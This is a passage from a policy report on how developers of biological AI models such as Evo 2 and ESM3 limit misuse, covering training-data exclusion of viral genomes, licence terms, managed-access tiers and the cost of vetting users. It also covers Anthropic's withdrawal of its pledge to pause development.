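Some developers write a public purpose into their organisation's legal form. EvolutionaryScale was a public-benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, where many American companies register, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to strike that balance. Those shareholders may be the people who would profit if the company dropped a costly limit. The legal form also did not stop EvolutionaryScale from protecting its revenue. Its *Community License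 Agreement* prohibited commercial use and drug discovery with the open version of ESM3.

A non-profit has no shareholders to satisfy. Public officials can intervene if its managers divert money for private gain, but they do not normally judge whether it releases models responsibly. Its mission may also favour openness. Biohub aims to cure and prevent disease, and Chan explained the May 2026 release by saying that open science speeds up discovery.

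EvolutionaryScale's staff joined Biohub, a charity, in November 2025, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction with Chan Zuckerberg* (2025), and Rives became Biohub's head of science. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) describes the new releases as open source. *Biohub releases open-source AI world model for protein drug design*, on the news site Particle News, gives the licence as MIT, a standard licence that forbids no uses. EvolutionaryScale had restricted the open ESM3 to non-commercial work, so the terms loosened after the team moved to the charity.

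One of the released models, ESMFold2, can design proteins that bind to a chosen target. In Biohub's laboratory tests, 15–29% of its antibody-derived designs bound their targets. Chai had reported a success rate within that range for Chai-2, which is available only to partners. The two groups tested different targets, so the figures don't show which model is better. But Biohub released a model with a similar kind of ability for free less than a year after Chai's announcement. A non-profit lacks a commercial reason that a company has for keeping such a model closed, and won't necessarily keep it closed for biosecurity reasons just because it is a non-profit.

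A developer's pledge also may not carry over when its staff move to a new organisation. If EvolutionaryScale had pledged to keep dangerous viral data out of all its future models, the pledge would not automatically have bound Biohub.

### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

A developer of biological AI models could publish a safety framework like those of the frontier laboratories, with clearer terms than the 2024 pledge. Anthropic's record suggests that this would make a broken or abandoned promise easier to see but would do little to prevent one. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company promised in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026.

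Anthropic's explanation was close to the pessimistic argument about competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on, the rivals would set the pace and the world could be less safe. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who ordered his sailors to tie him up and not release him, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Anthropic's pledge had no such safeguard, because nobody outside the company could enforce it.

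This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's looser biology filters that competition can undo a safety promise, because in this case the company itself cited its rivals. But the promise concerned a pause in developing general-purpose models, not a limit on a biological model. A frontier laboratory that paused could lose its place in the market, whereas leaving some viral data out of a protein model may put its developer at very little disadvantage, so a promise to do so should be easier to keep.

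Anthropic publishes earlier versions of its policy along with marked-up copies, so the change is easy to see. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and external review and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy a "voluntary framework" and presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. Frequent updates may be sensible when the technology changes quickly, but they give a rival little assurance that any particular promise will last.

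California's SB 53 gives such policies some legal force. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if a large frontier developer fails to follow its own published framework. The developer may still change the framework, including by dropping a commitment, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law covers almost no developers of biological models.

A conditional promise might last longer. Several developers could agree to keep certain viral data out of their open genome models for as long as the others did the same, and let an outside expert inspect each training set. None would then have to worry about being the only one to exclude the data. They would still have to decide in advance what to do if a developer outside the agreement released a model trained on it.

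## What restraint costs a developer and what it buys

A developer can keep a promise more easily if the limit is a small burden, and the burden varies widely between limits. Leaving viral genomes out of a training set takes some work once and makes the model less useful to some scientists. Vetting users requires the developer to run a service for as long as anyone wants the model.

### What Evo 2 lost in performance

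The exclusion weakened Evo 2 on human viruses, as its developers had intended. In one test, Brixi and colleagues found that the model was worse at predicting DNA from viruses on a US government list of dangerous agents than from harmless viruses or viruses that infect bacteria and archaea.

The model did much better on other subjects. It was competitive with leading protein language models of a similar type at predicting the effects of mutations in bacterial and human proteins, and it set a new best result for RNA that does not encode proteins. According to Arc Institute, it was over 90% accurate at telling harmless from potentially harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer.

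Evo 2 did less well in an independent test. *Beyond the Black Box* examined variants of ACVRL1, a human gene linked to a blood vessel disorder, and scored programs on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 scored 0.797 on 309 variants. On a set of 39 variants used to compare several programs, it scored 0.708 and AlphaMissense scored 0.935. The samples were small, and only 13 of the 309 variants were classed as benign. The viruses left out of Evo 2's training data are unlikely to explain the gap, because the gene is human.

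Rivera concludes that leaving out data did not significantly harm the general performance of either the first Evo or the open version of ESM3. The effect on Evo 2's general performance is uncertain because nobody has published a version trained with the excluded viruses. A developer competing on benchmark scores also has little to lose from excluding viruses, since only 24 of the 217 sets of measurements in ProteinGym, a widely used benchmark for protein models, come from them.

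### Who loses by the exclusion

Vaccine and antiviral researchers lose the most. Rivera points out that data linking a virus's genome to disease severity could help someone make a worse pathogen, but that vaccine and drug developers need the same data. The exclusion also covers plant and animal viruses, few of which threaten humans, so it affects people who work on crop diseases and livestock vaccines.

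These researchers can turn to other models. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* introduces LucaVirus, a language model for viral genomes and proteins, and says that technical and biosafety problems had limited the use of the ESM and Evo models in virology. Such alternatives make the exclusion less of an obstacle to virologists, but also to attackers.

Evo 2's restricted training data makes it less useful for some gene-therapy work. Many therapies carry a gene into the patient's cells inside an adeno-associated virus (AAV). Evo 2's developers left AAV out of the training data because it infects humans, so the model is a poor starting point for redesigning the virus. It can still help design the DNA that controls where the inserted gene is active. Hani Goodarzi, one of the developers, gave the example of a therapy that switches on only in neurons or only in liver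 cells.

Early laboratory results support this second use. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an update from March 2026, reports that four of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference in DNA accessibility between two human cell lines. Accessible DNA is easier for a cell to switch on. The four successful designs are not a therapy, but they show that gene-therapy companies still have a reason to use the model despite the exclusion.

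### Adoption after a year

By then, according to the same update, users had downloaded Evo 2 more than 88,000 times from the code-sharing site GitHub and made 380 copies of the project to work on. The Evo 2 models had over 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the training dataset had more than 48,000. Other papers had cited the preprint over 200 times. The peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), still described the model as fully open.

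Arc's examples of how people use the model are in areas where the exclusion left its abilities intact. One group applied it to genetic variants linked to Alzheimer's disease, and another tested it on the genomes of farm animals. Arc's own researchers fine-tuned it to design bacteriophages, and 16 of the 285 designs they tested worked.

These figures show that a model can attract plenty of interest without data on human viruses. They don't show how much the exclusion reduced interest, because there is no comparison with an otherwise identical model that included the viruses. The counts don't include a virologist who read about the exclusion and chose another tool. Downloads are also a poor measure of the number of people using a model, since one laboratory or automated program may download it many times. And Evo 2 had other attractions, since it was free, unusually large for an open model,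 and available through NVIDIA's software.

Researchers could roughly estimate how much use Evo 2 loses because its training data excludes viruses of humans, animals and plants. They could compare the share of Evo 2 papers that concern these viruses with the share for a general model trained on them. They could also ask virologists which models they rejected and why. Even a large difference between the shares would matter little to Arc, which earns nothing from downloads, but a company could use it to estimate lost sales.

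### NTI's tiers of access

Managed access places a more visible burden on developers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, NTI, 2026) proposes levels of access, with stricter checks for riskier models. It draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a September 2025 workshop. The levels apply to finished models, unlike the Biosecurity Data Levels, which apply to data.

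| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, very low** | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| **2, low** | General protein or genome model that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| **3, medium** | Designs AAV variants that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
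| **4, high** | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A user would count as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing a link to a relevant institution or group. To establish a reason for access, the developer would confirm the person's identity more carefully, for example by video call or from an official document, and look for publications or other signs of scientific work. For a specific project, it would also examine grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight, and might contact a colleague who knows the plans. Even these checks are lighter than those DNA makers often run for dangerous sequences, which can include a signed approval from a biosafety officer.

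From level 2 up, the rules are looser for a hosted version because the host can watch for unusual use and refuse requests. Carter and Butchello add that hosting can widen access, since many biologists lack the computers or skills to run a downloaded model. A developer might therefore gain users by offering a hosted service, while losing those who want the weights.

Carter and Butchello do not classify Evo 2, but their example of a level 2 model resembles it. At that level, Arc would check the email address and affiliation of anyone who wanted the weights, and leave the hosted version open to all. The successful bacteriophage designs could justify a higher level, because Carter and Butchello treat laboratory validation of novel designs as a reason for more caution. But the absence of human viruses from the training data is a reason to keep the level lower.

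### Who would pay for the checks

Carter and Butchello want funders to cover much of the cost. Funders would support new hosting platforms where necessary, pay for standard licences and tools for checking users, and offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access rules.

Rivera objects that most academic groups could not afford managed access. They would have to rent servers and build and maintain the interface, probably without extra money or staff. They would also find it hard to judge which applicants are trustworthy, and their mistakes could shut out scientists at lesser-known institutions. Carter and Butchello, whose report Rivera contributed to as one of the experts, share much of this concern. They accept that even a simple registration system could be hard to maintain where staff change often.

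The case studies support this, although they give no sums. Small organisations mentioned the cost of cloud computing, legal fees and staff time. One foundation spent a lot of time and money on licences for its datasets because contributors wanted different terms. National laboratories in the United States found managed access much easier because they already had computers, lawyers and procedures for vetting partners. But one of them had trouble publishing results from a restricted model of epidemics, because few journals would accept the work without open access to the model. That is a serious problem for academics, who need publications to get jobs and grants.

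Neither Rivera nor Carter and Butchello estimate what a typical group would spend. The main costs can be separated in a simple formula:

annual cost = H + n × c

Here H is the fixed cost of hosting, maintenance and legal advice, n is the number of new users and c is the cost of checking each one. The Institute for Progress cited $14.04 as the cost of a human check on a DNA customer. Suppose a university group has 500 new users a year and fixed costs of $60,000, an invented but plausible sum. At $14.04 each, the checks would cost about $7,000, so fixed costs would make up nearly 90% of the total. If ten groups shared a platform with fixed costs of $150,000, each would pay $15,000 of those costs instead of $60,000. This helps explain why Carter and Butchello favour shared platforms, and why Rivera suggests that the Department of Energy's national laboratories could host risky models.

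Vetting looks affordable for a large developer. If each of Evo 2's 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face had come from a different person, human checks would have cost about $1.4 million. The real number was probably much lower, and automated email checks would cost less than human ones. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ operations costs in the high millions of dollars, and Evo 2 took more than twice that many operations. Evo 2 is already available through hosted services, so Arc could have restricted the weights without having to set up hosting from scratch.

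For some small models, by contrast, a year of hosting and user checks could cost far more than training. Epoch AI's database includes models that one processor could train in about a day. If such a model is risky enough to need managed access, its developers will probably need outside money or may decide not to release it.

Offering a model only as a hosted service can also hold back research. Researchers used Evo 2 to train a compact model of how DNA folds, which cut the time and memory needed for later work by a factor of 500 compared with Evo 2. Projects like this often depend on access to a model's internal workings, which hosted services usually withhold. Carter and Butchello note that some services allow fine-tuning without handing over the weights, and their framework would give approved users the full model. But each approval takes time, and a scientist with a speculative idea may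 not bother to apply.

### What the cost buys

Data exclusion makes misuse harder without ruling it out. Epoch AI cautions that once a model's weights are public, users may be able to recover an ability that the developers tried to leave out. Those without the data and expertise to do so will still get little help from Evo 2 with human viruses. The commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* cites the exclusion as evidence that the choice of data shapes what a model can do. It also warns that private or state-controlled datasets could give models abilities that outsiders can't easily assess.

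The exclusion also helps prevent accidents. Arc argues that because Evo 2 produces effectively random sequences for human viral proteins, bacteriophages designed with it are very unlikely to damage human cells. This benefit holds even if an attacker can restore the missing ability, because a scientist designing phages has no reason to do so.

Managed access can offer more protection because the developer can question a user who suddenly sends thousands of requests, and can withdraw access. The checks would still miss a malicious scientist with a real job and a plausible project. They would also achieve little if a similar model were free to download. This is a particular risk at level 2, where Carter and Butchello expect many alternatives.

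Developers might soon abandon a weak safeguard. If skilled users can get round an exclusion, a developer may question whether so small a benefit justifies disappointing vaccine researchers. A new manager who had no part in the original decision might find that argument especially persuasive.

One could instead infer that a weak safeguard lasts because removing it gains the developer almost nothing. Users who need the missing ability can train the model further or choose a specialised one, so they have less reason to press the developer for it. Removing the exclusion would also require new safety tests and might attract criticism.

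Arc's record supports the second inference. Outsiders fine-tuned the first Evo on the excluded kinds of virus soon after its release, so Arc knew the safeguard was weak, yet it left those viruses out of Evo 2 as well. But Arc is a non-profit with many users outside virology. A company that sold its model mainly to vaccine makers would lose far more from the same exclusion, and the first inference would probably describe it better.

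### The limits ranked by cost and protection

Most limits that protect more also burden the developer more. The ranking below is a judgement based on evidence about each kind of limit, since nobody appears to have measured their burdens and effects side by side. It assumes the developer would otherwise share its model widely.

| Limit, from cheapest to most expensive | Cost to the developer | Protection | Commercial use likely to press first |
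|---|---|---|---|
| **Biosecurity clause in a licence** | Very low, mainly legal drafting | Very low | Vaccine research on pathogens the clause names |
| **Data exclusion with open weights** | Low for a general model, high for a virology model | Low to moderate | Design of viral carriers for gene therapy |
| **Hosted access with basic checks** | Moderate, mainly hosting and upkeep | Moderate | Private fine-tuning by drug companies |
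| **Hosted access with project checks** | High, because of staff time and lost users | Fairly high if no open equivalent exists | Urgent vaccine work and resale through software platforms |
| **No outside access** | Highest, because it gives up all outside users | Highest while the weights stay secure | Partnerships with drug companies |

Pressure to relax data exclusion will probably come from gene therapy before it comes from vaccine development. AAV is a common tool in gene therapy, and a company that works with it can reasonably say that it is not trying to study a dangerous pathogen. A developer could restore AAV genomes to the training data and still exclude influenza viruses and coronaviruses. This exception might be sensible, but it would replace a simple rule excluding all viruses that infect eukaryotes with a list that other customers could ask to change. It would also carry risk,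 since Carter and Butchello put a model that designs immune-evading AAV variants at level 3.

Vaccine makers have a stronger need for the excluded data, but they may put less pressure on the developers of general models. Large vaccine makers can train a model on their own measurements, which may suit them better than a general model would. Vaccine makers would put much more pressure on a company that sold a virology model, and for that kind of model, managed access is a more realistic limit than excluding data.

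If a developer requires basic checks for access, the pressure to loosen its limits is likely to come from drug companies. They can easily prove who they are, but they may want to fine-tune the model on confidential data without sending that data to someone else's server. The developer could give them the weights under contract, but someone could steal or leak each extra copy.

Project checks would be hardest to maintain during an outbreak, when a vaccine company may need access within hours, before it has written a formal plan. Developers could approve likely users in advance. Companies that run subscription platforms offering many biological models pose a more routine problem, because they want to add a model once and let all their customers use it. A developer would have to trust the platform's vetting or check each subscriber itself, and if those individual checks were too slow, the platform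 company could offer a rival's model instead.
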